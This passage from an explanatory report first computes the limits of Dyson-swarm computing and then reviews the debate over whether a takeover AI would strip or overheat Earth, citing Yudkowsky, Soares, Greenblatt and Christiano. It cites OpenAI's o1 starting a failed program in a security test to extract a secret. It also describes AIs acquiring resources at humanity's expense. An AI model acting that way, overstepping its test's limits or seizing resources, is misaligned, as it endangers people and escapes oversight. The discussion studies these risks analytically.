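T = T∗√(R∗/R).

For the Sun, T∗ is 5,772 kelvin. A complete swarm would be at 394 kelvin at the Earth's distance and 633 kelvin at Mercury's (calculated for this reference). A lone panel at the Earth's distance would be cooler, at 331 kelvin, because it can radiate from both faces.

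### Wright's formula

Sunlight already carries some entropy when it arrives, and the waste heat carries away more. The difference is the amount of disorder that the swarm can get rid of by erasing bits. Black surfaces radiate entropy at a rate of 4/3 times their power divided by their temperature, so for a star of power L the difference is (4/3)L/T − (4/3)L/T∗. Dividing by k ln 2, the entropy of one bit, gives the number of erasures per second:

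r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T∗).

The middle factor is the power divided by the Landauer limit. The last is the Carnot efficiency, the share of the sunlight that an ideal engine could turn into useful work, which is 93% for a swarm at the Earth's distance.

The factor of 4/3 implies an average of only ¾kT ln 2 per bit. Wright explains that this doesn't violate the Landauer limit, because the limit applies to small amounts of heat released at a single temperature. If a radiator starts out very cold and warms up a little with each erasure, the first erasures take less energy than the last. Thermal radiation can carry away entropy in the same way, because some of it behaves as if it came from a colder surface.

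At the Earth's distance, the formula allows 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second (calculated for this reference). *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives about the same rate for a swarm at 290 kelvin that is 90% efficient.

### Hot and close, then larger and colder

A builder with only enough matter for a few collectors would do best to put them very close to the Sun. The intensity of sunlight varies with the inverse square of the distance, so moving closer more than makes up for the extra energy each erasure needs at a higher temperature. By Wright's formula, the best place is 1.8 solar radii from the Sun's center, where the collectors would be at about 4,300 kelvin (calculated for this reference). They would melt there, so in practice the builder would put them as close as they could survive.

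Doubling the matter doubles the light caught, and therefore the throughput, until the collectors completely surround the Sun. At 1,000 kelvin, a complete swarm would need only about a third of the Moon's mass (calculated for this reference), assuming collectors that weigh 3.92 kilograms per square meter, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury.

Once the swarm catches most of the light, extra matter can only make it larger and colder. For collectors of a given thickness, area is proportional to mass M, so the radius grows as M^(1/2). Temperature T is inversely proportional to the square root of the radius, so it falls as M^(−1/4), and the erasure rate is roughly proportional to 1/T. **When a swarm already catches most of its star's light, its throughput at the Landauer limit grows only as the fourth root of its mass.** Doubling the mass raises throughput by about 20%, and doubling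 the throughput takes 16 times the mass.

Real collectors would sometimes shade each other. Wright finds that if their orbits were random, the best swarm would have about 70% of the radius of a complete shell with the same total collector area. It would catch about 87% of the light and do about a quarter less computing than the shell (both figures calculated for this reference). The swarm would still follow the fourth-root law.

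### What the Earth would add

The table shows the results of Wright's formula for swarms made from half the mass of each planet, the share of Mercury that Armstrong and Sandberg assume is suitable. All the figures were calculated for this reference, assuming that the collectors have a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square meter and don't shade each other.

| Source of matter | Mass used | Distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | Temperature | Erasures per second |
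|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a third of the Moon | 2.6 × 10²² kg | 0.15 | 1,000 K | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Mercury | 1.7 × 10²³ kg | 0.39 | 633 K | 7.5 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Mercury and Earth | 3.2 × 10²⁴ kg | 1.7 | 303 K | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| All four rocky planets | 5.9 × 10²⁴ kg | 2.3 | 259 K | 2.0 × 10⁴⁷ |

Adding the Earth to the Mercury swarm would increase its mass 19-fold but its throughput only 2.2-fold. Each kilogram from the Earth would add about a fifteenth as much throughput as a kilogram from Mercury did. If the builder had already used Venus and Mars, adding the Earth would increase throughput by only 20% (calculated for this reference).

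Despite these percentages, the Earth may be worth taking apart if the builder has no better use for its machines, because 2.2 times the throughput is a large gain. The work could be slow, though, because of the heat.

Communication would also be slower across a larger swarm. Light would take about 6 minutes to cross the Mercury swarm and about 28 minutes for the combined one (calculated for this reference). In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, another message to the same mailing list, Bradbury (1999) agrees that size brings diminishing returns for this reason. For problems that need a lot of communication, he suggests small, cold computers clustered together, which would use much less than the Sun's full power.

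Today's chips slow down at 85 °C. To keep them below that temperature, a complete swarm would have to be 1.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At 3.92 kilograms per square meter, it would need about ten times the matter in half of Mercury (calculated for this reference). A builder that couldn't make heat-resistant chips would therefore have a stronger reason to want more matter, unless it could make its collectors thinner.

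### Thinner collectors

These results depend heavily on thickness. Lacki estimates that a Dyson sphere with a tonne of material per square meter, about as much as a building wall, would have 60 times the Earth's mass. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) finds that the Earth's mass could make a shell at 4.5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which works out at about a kilogram per square meter.

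Solar sails are much lighter, at 1 to 10 grams per square meter. If half of Mercury were made into film at 5 grams per square meter, the swarm could expand to nearly 11 times the Earth's distance and cool to 120 kelvin. It would do 5.8 times as much computing as the thicker Mercury swarm, so making the collectors thinner would help more than adding the Earth. But adding half of the Earth to the thin swarm would still double its throughput, because the fourth-root law holds at any thickness (all calculated for this reference).

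Sunlight would blow away film lighter than about 0.8 grams per square meter. *Dyson Spheres*, an earlier paper by Wright, says that a Jupiter mass of film at this limit would make a shell 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, at 71 kelvin. By the paper's formulas, the shell would actually be nearly 3,000 times as far out as Earth, at about 7 kelvin (calculated for this reference). Light pressure is therefore less of an obstacle to very cold swarms than the paper suggests.

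In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) accepts Wright's scaling but doubts that matter would be the scarce resource. Garrett imagines computers spread thinly through the outer solar system, where the cold would let their wiring superconduct without refrigeration and let each joule erase more bits. At 12 kelvin, the film needed for a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would weigh about 8 × 10²² kilograms, slightly more than the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. The film needed for all of the Sun's output would weigh 40% as much as Jupiter.

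This arrangement does the most computing per joule it collects, but it leaves most of the sunlight uncollected. The same 8 × 10²² kilograms of film could surround the Sun completely at 7.5 times the Earth's distance. It would then do about a twelfth as much computing per joule but about 800 times as much per second (calculated for this reference). Since a builder can't save sunlight for later, I think Wright's arrangement makes more sense for a machine that runs on sunlight. Garrett's would suit a builder with a limited store of fuel, or one that could slow the Sun's burning by removing gas.

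### Do nested layers help?

Wright finds that nested layers allow no extra computation at the Landauer limit. An inner layer at temperature T₁ can do a number of erasures proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T∗, where T∗ is the star's temperature, and an outer layer at T₂ can do a number proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T∗, which is what the outer layer could do alone.

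Nesting does little harm either if the engines are ideal. Leaving the Mercury swarm where it was and putting the Earth's material in a second layer outside it would give a total only about 1% lower than combining them into one large swarm. Real engines fall short of the Carnot efficiency because they have to run at a useful speed. With a common formula for engines run at maximum power, efficiency = 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot), the two layers would do about 20% less than a single swarm (both percentages calculated for this reference).

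The result is different for hardware that uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Colder surroundings don't reduce the energy each operation needs, so the number of operations depends on how much work the engines supply. Energy is conserved, so the heat from one layer contains as much energy as the sunlight that came in, and the next layer can extract work from it again if that layer is colder. In Wright's example, five layers at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could together do work at 3.56 times the Sun's output, compared with just under 1 times at most for a single layer.

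The colder layers would need a huge amount of material. The 10-kelvin layer would be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and even at 5 grams per square meter it would weigh almost twice as much as Jupiter. With ideal engines and any number of layers, doubling the mass of the coldest layer would add work equal to at most 17% of the Sun's output (calculated for this reference).

Bradbury probably designed for gates like these, which use far more energy than the Landauer limit. The throughput estimate that Gurses lists for his design assumes about 35,000 times that limit per operation at 300 kelvin (ratio calculated for this reference). Reusing heat would help such gates, as Bradbury claimed, even though Wright is correct that a Matrioshka brain isn't the best design for perfect ones. A builder with Bradbury's gates would still gain far more from improving them than from adding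 layers.

### If the machine is reversible

Wright's formula counts erased bits. In a footnote, Wright says reversible computing might avoid the limit, although the machine would still have to erase its errors. The formula therefore limits how many errors a reversible swarm can erase, but not how many steps it can take.

Extra matter in Wright's swarm adds radiator area, which lowers the temperature. A reversible machine instead uses it for more processors, each running more slowly. With power fixed at the Sun's output, throughput then grows as the square root of the mass.

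Under the area-and-volume law in *Engines of Parsimony*, a solid sphere's computing rate grows as the 5/6 power of its mass. This is faster than for a swarm that already catches all of its star's light, because a larger sphere has more surface and can draw more power, while the swarm has no more starlight to collect.

The table, calculated for this reference, compares how much half of the Earth would add to different machines built from half of Mercury. Gates like today's use 0.65 femtojoules per operation, and the reversible devices are the 10⁻¹⁵-kilogram ones from the earlier examples. The table treats all of the matter as working devices and leaves out static loss.

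| Machine | Mercury only | Mercury and Earth | Growth with mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates like today's, one layer | 5.2 × 10⁴¹ per second | 5.6 × 10⁴¹ per second | almost none |
| Gates like today's, Earth as a second layer | 5.2 × 10⁴¹ per second | 8.3 × 10⁴¹ per second | logarithmic at best |
| Perfect irreversible gates | 7.5 × 10⁴⁶ per second | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ per second | M^(1/4) |
| Reversible devices | 2.9 × 10⁴⁴ per second | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ per second | M^(1/2) |
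| Memory, one bit per device | 1.7 × 10³⁸ bits | 3.2 × 10³⁹ bits | M |

The reversible machine gains more from the Earth than the one with perfect gates, but it still does over a hundred times less computing because the perfect gates are much more idealized. If the perfect gates also weighed 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, each one in the Mercury swarm would have to erase about 450 million bits per second without using more energy than the Landauer limit. To match them with the same amount of matter, the reversible devices would have to lose about 65,000 times less energy at any given speed (both figures calculated for this reference). So reversible computing doesn't necessarily do more computing in a swarm with this much power.

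Clearing errors would hardly affect the reversible machine. Even if every step caused an error that took one erasure to clear, clearing them all would use less than 1% of the combined swarm's power (calculated for this reference).

Static loss matters much more, because it determines how much hardware can be added before the square-root law stops holding. If the devices leaked as much as present chips do, adding hardware would stop helping at about 10¹⁸ kilograms, a thousandth of the mass of Ceres. If the only static loss came from rebuilding each part every 11 years, adding hardware would keep helping up to about 100 times the Earth's mass. For the 10¹⁵-watt machine on the ground, the limit would be less than a billionth of the Earth's mass (both calculated for this reference). A builder that moved from the Earth's surface to a Dyson swarm would have vastly more power and could therefore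 use far more matter.

Memory capacity is proportional to mass, and storing a bit takes very little power if the hardware is durable. Bradbury expects Matrioshka brains to get colder as they age because they would add outer layers just for long-term storage. A builder that wanted to keep everything it had ever computed could fill a second Earth's mass of memory as easily as the first.

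## Would human bodies and habitats be in demand, or only energy?

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) warned that an AI able to rearrange all the matter in the solar system could kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky argued that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, which is whatever the AI could have made from their atoms.

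A builder would give up very little by sparing human bodies. Eight billion people averaging 60 kilograms have a total mass of about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms, or one part in 10¹³ of the Earth's mass. Roughly two thirds of human body mass is oxygen, which is also common in rock, and the air holds 10,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies. Getting the same amount of carbon from limestone would take about as much energy as people now use in two and a half days (calculated for this reference). A builder would gain far more from people's land and sunlight, and its waste heat could kill everyone even if the builder wanted nothing that people have.

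### What each shortage would put at risk

A builder that was short of matter would want the planet itself. Digging up the ground would kill the people who live on it, whether or not the builder collected their bodies. Buildings, roads and machines weigh about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, over 2,000 times as much as people, and contain already refined metals. The builder would probably strip cities long before it had any reason to collect bodies.

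If power were short, the builder would want sunlight and somewhere to collect it. Solar panels that delivered 20 terawatts, the present rate of human energy use, would cover about 540,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of France. If their power output doubled eight times by adding panels, they would cover all the land on Earth (calculated for this reference, at 20% efficiency). Deuterium fusion would leave the land free but add more heat.

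If heat were the limit, nothing that people own would help. The builder would simply use up the planet's remaining capacity to shed heat.

Errors and worn-out parts could also set the limit, in which case extra matter would have little value. In the earlier example of a 10¹⁵-watt machine whose parts wore out as fast as today's chips, human bodies could supply at most 0.03% of the hardware worth running (calculated for this reference).

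### Why a small share is no protection

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because the solar system has plenty of other resources. Yudkowsky is responding to some people who want faster AI development, who argue that it would, since the asteroids have metals and space has far more sunlight. The Earth intercepts only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is the same share, and notes that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

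An indifferent builder will take something if G > C, where G is what it gains by having the thing and C is what it gives up to take it. If the builder places some value V on letting people keep it, the condition becomes G > C + V. Neither condition includes the builder's total wealth, so the thing being tiny compared with that wealth doesn't settle whether the builder will take it, although great wealth does make generosity a smaller sacrifice.

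The sunlight reaching Earth easily passes this test. It totals 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, almost 9,000 times present human energy use. Within days, a collector near Mercury's orbit would gather as much energy as was used to build it.

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, applies the same test to living things. He argues that an AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun, so burning plants and animals would be worthwhile if it released more energy than it takes to collect them. By Freitas's figures, all the living matter on land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules, or 24 years of present human energy use. But the Earth receives about that much energy from sunlight in a day (calculated for this reference), so it would matter only to a builder that was still small.

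Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that always wants more, which this report assumes. The essay gives a commercial reason to expect one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program to get a secret, but the program had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and make it output the secret. An AI with no ambition might also build ambitious ones to do its work.

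### A dark, hot Earth

A complete swarm around the Sun at Mercury's distance has to give off as much energy as it absorbs, so the Earth would still receive 1,361 watts per square meter of cross-section, as infrared instead of visible light. Soares expects the Earth to freeze once an AI has enclosed the Sun, but that would happen only if the AI sent its waste heat somewhere else.

Crops would die in the dark, but the planet would probably get hotter. The Earth now reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives, and it would reflect much less infrared. The infrared would average 340 watts per square meter over the whole surface. If the Earth absorbed more than 87% of that, it would pass the 295 watts per square meter at which a runaway greenhouse begins (calculated for this reference). This is only a rough guide, because heat absorbed high in the air warms the ground less.

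Yudkowsky imagines asking the AI to leave a hole in the swarm so that some ordinary sunlight reaches the Earth. The hole would have to be much larger than the essay's figure suggests. The Sun is over a hundred times as wide as the Earth, so the light that reaches us from its whole disk passes through a patch about 860,000 kilometers across at Mercury's distance. A hole that size would let out 0.0014% of the Sun's output, about 30,000 times what the Earth receives, but extra collectors behind the hole could catch most of the light that missed the planet (all calculated for this reference).

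A hole in the swarm would not be enough to keep people alive, because the rest of the swarm would still shine on the Earth in infrared, and the planet would receive about twice as much energy as it does now. The builder would also have to block the infrared or aim it elsewhere. A reflective screen 1.5 million kilometers from the Earth, with a gap for the Sun, would have to be about 1.3 million kilometers wide. At 3.92 kilograms per square meter, it would weigh 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, or 0.003% of the swarm's mass. With this simple design, the hole and the screen would together reduce the builder's throughput by about 0.002%. The equivalent share of Arnault's fortune rises from $77 to about $3.6 million (calculated for this reference, using perfect irreversible gates).

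A builder could make the Earth uninhabitable without touching it, by taking apart Mercury, Venus and Mars instead. Half of their mass would make a complete swarm at 1.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with a temperature of about 309 kelvin. The Earth, inside the swarm, would keep all its sunlight but also receive about 510 watts per square meter of infrared from every direction, far more than it could shed without a runaway greenhouse effect (calculated for this reference).

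### "Cooked"

Heat would endanger people on Earth long before anyone built a swarm. On the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the Earth can radiate only so much heat. If an AI kept building fusion plants and computing centers, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense", according to Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots*.

The Earth's heat limits, worked out earlier, support this argument, which needs fewer assumptions than the one about atoms. It requires only that the builder keep adding machines on the ground, not that the builder want anything that belongs to people.

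*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* lists boiling the oceans for coolant among the technologies in the last scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It cites a paper by Freitas that is mainly about a different danger, machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves. People would die well before the water boiled, so their survival doesn't depend on whether a builder would heat the oceans that much.

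Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with Soares about much else, also considers heat and pollution from rapid industrial growth a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

### What would run short first

Living people might be in demand as workers at first, because a builder would need them to run its mines, factories and power plants until robots could do every job. A skilled electrician's work would be worth much more to the builder than the 60 kilograms of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen in the electrician's body.

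How long that lasted would depend on how fast machines could make more machines. American factories produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they made only more factories, they would double in about two years, and better management might bring that down to a year or less. Smaller machines could double faster. Fruit flies, which have brains and can find their own food, can double their numbers in days.

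In the earlier examples, the builder's power use doubled every year from 20 terawatts, but growth could speed up as the builder learned to make robots more cheaply. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took a fifth less time than the last, the builder would pass Freitas's limit of 10¹⁵ watts after about 3.6 years instead of almost six, and the runaway threshold 11 months after that (calculated for this reference). The oceans would delay the warming somewhat.

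During those years, the builder would be short of materials, such as copper, that a larger machine could easily do without. By Turyshev's figures, the packaging and wiring for 10¹⁴ watts of chips could take up to 600 million tonnes of copper if half their weight is copper (calculated for this reference). People have roughly 500 million tonnes in use, much of it in buildings and power grids. A builder that hadn't yet switched to aluminum might find it quicker to pull wires out of cities than to open new mines.

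Plants and animals would also be worth most at this stage. If the builder's power use started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, burning all living matter on land would meet its needs for about four years. But coal, oil and gas hold more than 40 times as much energy (both figures calculated for this reference), and the mines, wells and power plants to use them already exist.

These early shortages matter more to people than the final ones. If the Earth has already overheated, it makes no difference to them whether a machine around the Sun would eventually run short of matter or light. If the builder moved its industry to the Moon or Mercury before passing Freitas's limit, people might have many years before the swarm affected them. What happened to them after that would depend on whether the builder wanted the Earth's rock or blocked its sunlight.

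Soares gives another reason to doubt that an AI would wait. Even a little extra energy at the start could let it send out probes sooner, and probes that leave sooner can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range.

### What it would cost to spare people

A builder who waits a year loses access to about one part in six billion of the reachable universe (calculated for this reference). Light that leaves now can reach galaxies up to about 17 billion light-years away, measured by their present distances, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year every year.

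In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. Christiano also expects a delay closer to a month than a year.

The figures in this report suggest a slightly longer delay. Suppose a builder has reached Freitas's limit on the ground and wants to double in size without adding to the Earth's heat. Launching that much hardware on rockets like Starship would release as much heat as its industry on the ground does in five months, so the builder would have to pause everything else for about that long to stay within the limit (calculated for this reference). After that, it could grow in space. A builder that had sent self-copying factories to the Moon earlier would lose less time.

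Shading the planet would let a builder keep more industry on the ground. The sunshades described earlier would make room for another 2 × 10¹⁵ watts of waste heat. At 5 grams per square meter, they would weigh about 14 million tonnes, or some 92,000 Starship loads, which is less than 1% of the weight of the packaging and wiring for the extra chips (calculated for this reference, ignoring the push of sunlight on the shades). The shades would dim the light for crops only slightly, but adding many more would darken the Earth.

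Saving the people but not their habitat would take even fewer resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. But if crops grown under lamps turned 1% of the electricity into food, feeding eight billion people would take 80 terawatts, which is four times present human energy use but only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Redwood Research also considers uploading people by scanning their brains and running them as software. Greenblatt counts this as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it after thinking it over.

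The table compares these options. The prices were calculated for this reference, except in the last row, which gives Greenblatt's estimate.

| Way of sparing people | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|
| Leave the Earth's matter alone | About a sixth of the throughput of a swarm made from all four rocky planets |
| Let sunlight through a Mercury swarm and screen out its infrared | 0.002% of the swarm's throughput |
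| Pause for five months while moving growth into space | One part in 14 billion of the reachable universe |
| Keep everyone in shelters, at 100 tonnes per person | One part in 7 billion of the Earth's mass, and 80 terawatts |
| Run everyone as software | About a trillionth of all resources, or less |

The first figure looks enormous beside the others because it compares the Earth with a single solar system. For a builder that expected to reach 100 billion similar stars, it would be about two parts in a trillion. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, which is reasonable for a builder that can spread through many galaxies. But if travel between stars proved impractical, sparing the Earth could take a large share of all the resources the builder would ever have. This debate mostly assumes that such travel will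 be easy.

That first figure includes only the planet's matter. A swarm made from the other three planets would overheat the Earth unless the builder left large gaps in it or kept it closer to the Sun.

### How much would an AI have to care?

Greenblatt and Soares agree that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, but they disagree about whether an AI would be that indifferent.

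In the reply to Soares, Christiano estimates that killing people would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Almost any preference about people, for or against, would outweigh such a small gain. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honoring gods that most of their members don't believe in. Soares replies that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that still protects them once it becomes very powerful, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values fully.

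Greenblatt's first estimate was that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Industrial growth accounted for a 15% chance of extinction. The rest came mainly from violence during the takeover and from AIs that actively wanted people dead. In Greenblatt's view, slight concern for people would fail to protect them in three situations:

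1. The AI is so impatient that a month's delay seems expensive.
2. Several AIs are racing each other and can't agree to slow down.
3. The AI makes a mistake or never gets around to such a minor goal.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like having people around but always prefer having another galaxy.

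Greenblatt answered that there are two kinds of caring. An AI might set aside a fixed share of its resources for people, however much it had, or it might weigh people against other uses of the same resources. Greenblatt meant the first kind, and thinks most humans have some of it, since they wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this fitted humans better than AIs trained by trial and error.

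The builder's goal matters more than exactly how much computation it would lose by sparing the Earth. With perfect gates, the sunlight that falls on the Earth could power about 3 × 10³⁷ erasures per second in a Mercury swarm (calculated for this reference). A builder that wanted only to maximize its operations would never give that up, even if it were a billionth of the total, but one that reserved a billionth of its resources for people could spare the Earth.

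Another commenter estimated how much computing one person would displace. At 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, and with 8,000 kilograms of supplies and shelter per person, each second of a human life would displace about 10³⁹ operations. The Earth-sized reversible machine described earlier would do only about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per kilogram, so the commenter's rate is about 10²⁰ times too high for that kind of hardware (calculated for this reference). A lower rate reduces the number of operations each person displaces, but people still take up the same share of the builder's matter, so the correction wouldn't change the decision of a builder that cared only about total computation.

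In later comments, Greenblatt became more pessimistic. He put the chance that an AI would care enough about humans to spare them, if doing so took one ten-billionth of its resources, at about 35%. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25% to 35%. These numbers are guesses about the motives of AIs that don't exist yet, and nobody in the discussion had a way to test them.

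### Could people pay for their sunlight?

Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky argues that this principle, comparative advantage, doesn't show that an AI would rather trade with people than take what they have, because it assumes both sides go on existing. Nor does it show that people's work is worth more than the resources that keep them alive. When cars made horses' work less valuable, many horses went to glue factories.

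People might struggle to compete with computers for energy. The sunlight reaching the Earth amounts to about 22 megawatts per person. Collectors in space with 20% efficiency could run about 6,000 chips like the H100 on that, so each person's work would have to be worth more than that of 6,000 chips to pay for the full share. A person whose food was grown under lamps would need only about ten kilowatts, but that could still run 14 chips (calculated for this reference).

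Greenblatt thinks an AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also make such a deal with distant beings it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. Greenblatt gave a 75% chance that such rewards would be enough to keep people alive, provided the AI cared about these deals and nobody offered more for something else. A commenter objected that the AI's trading partners might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living one, and that an AI could store copies for many possible partners at once. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell people's stored brain-states to aliens, but doesn't think that is what most people mean by being left alone.

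Soares also mentions that an AI might kill people for a reason unrelated to resources, to stop them from building a competing superintelligence. Another commenter replies that guarding each person with several AI police would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. Christiano agrees that this threat would hardly matter to a very powerful AI, though a weaker one might kill many people to secure its position.

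Christiano's main worry is conflict between AIs. A builder with no rivals could wait five months and lose almost nothing. But a rival that kept doubling every year would be a third larger after those five months, and one that doubled every month would be 32 times as large (calculated for this reference). An AI facing such a rival might overheat the Earth even if it would have preferred not to.
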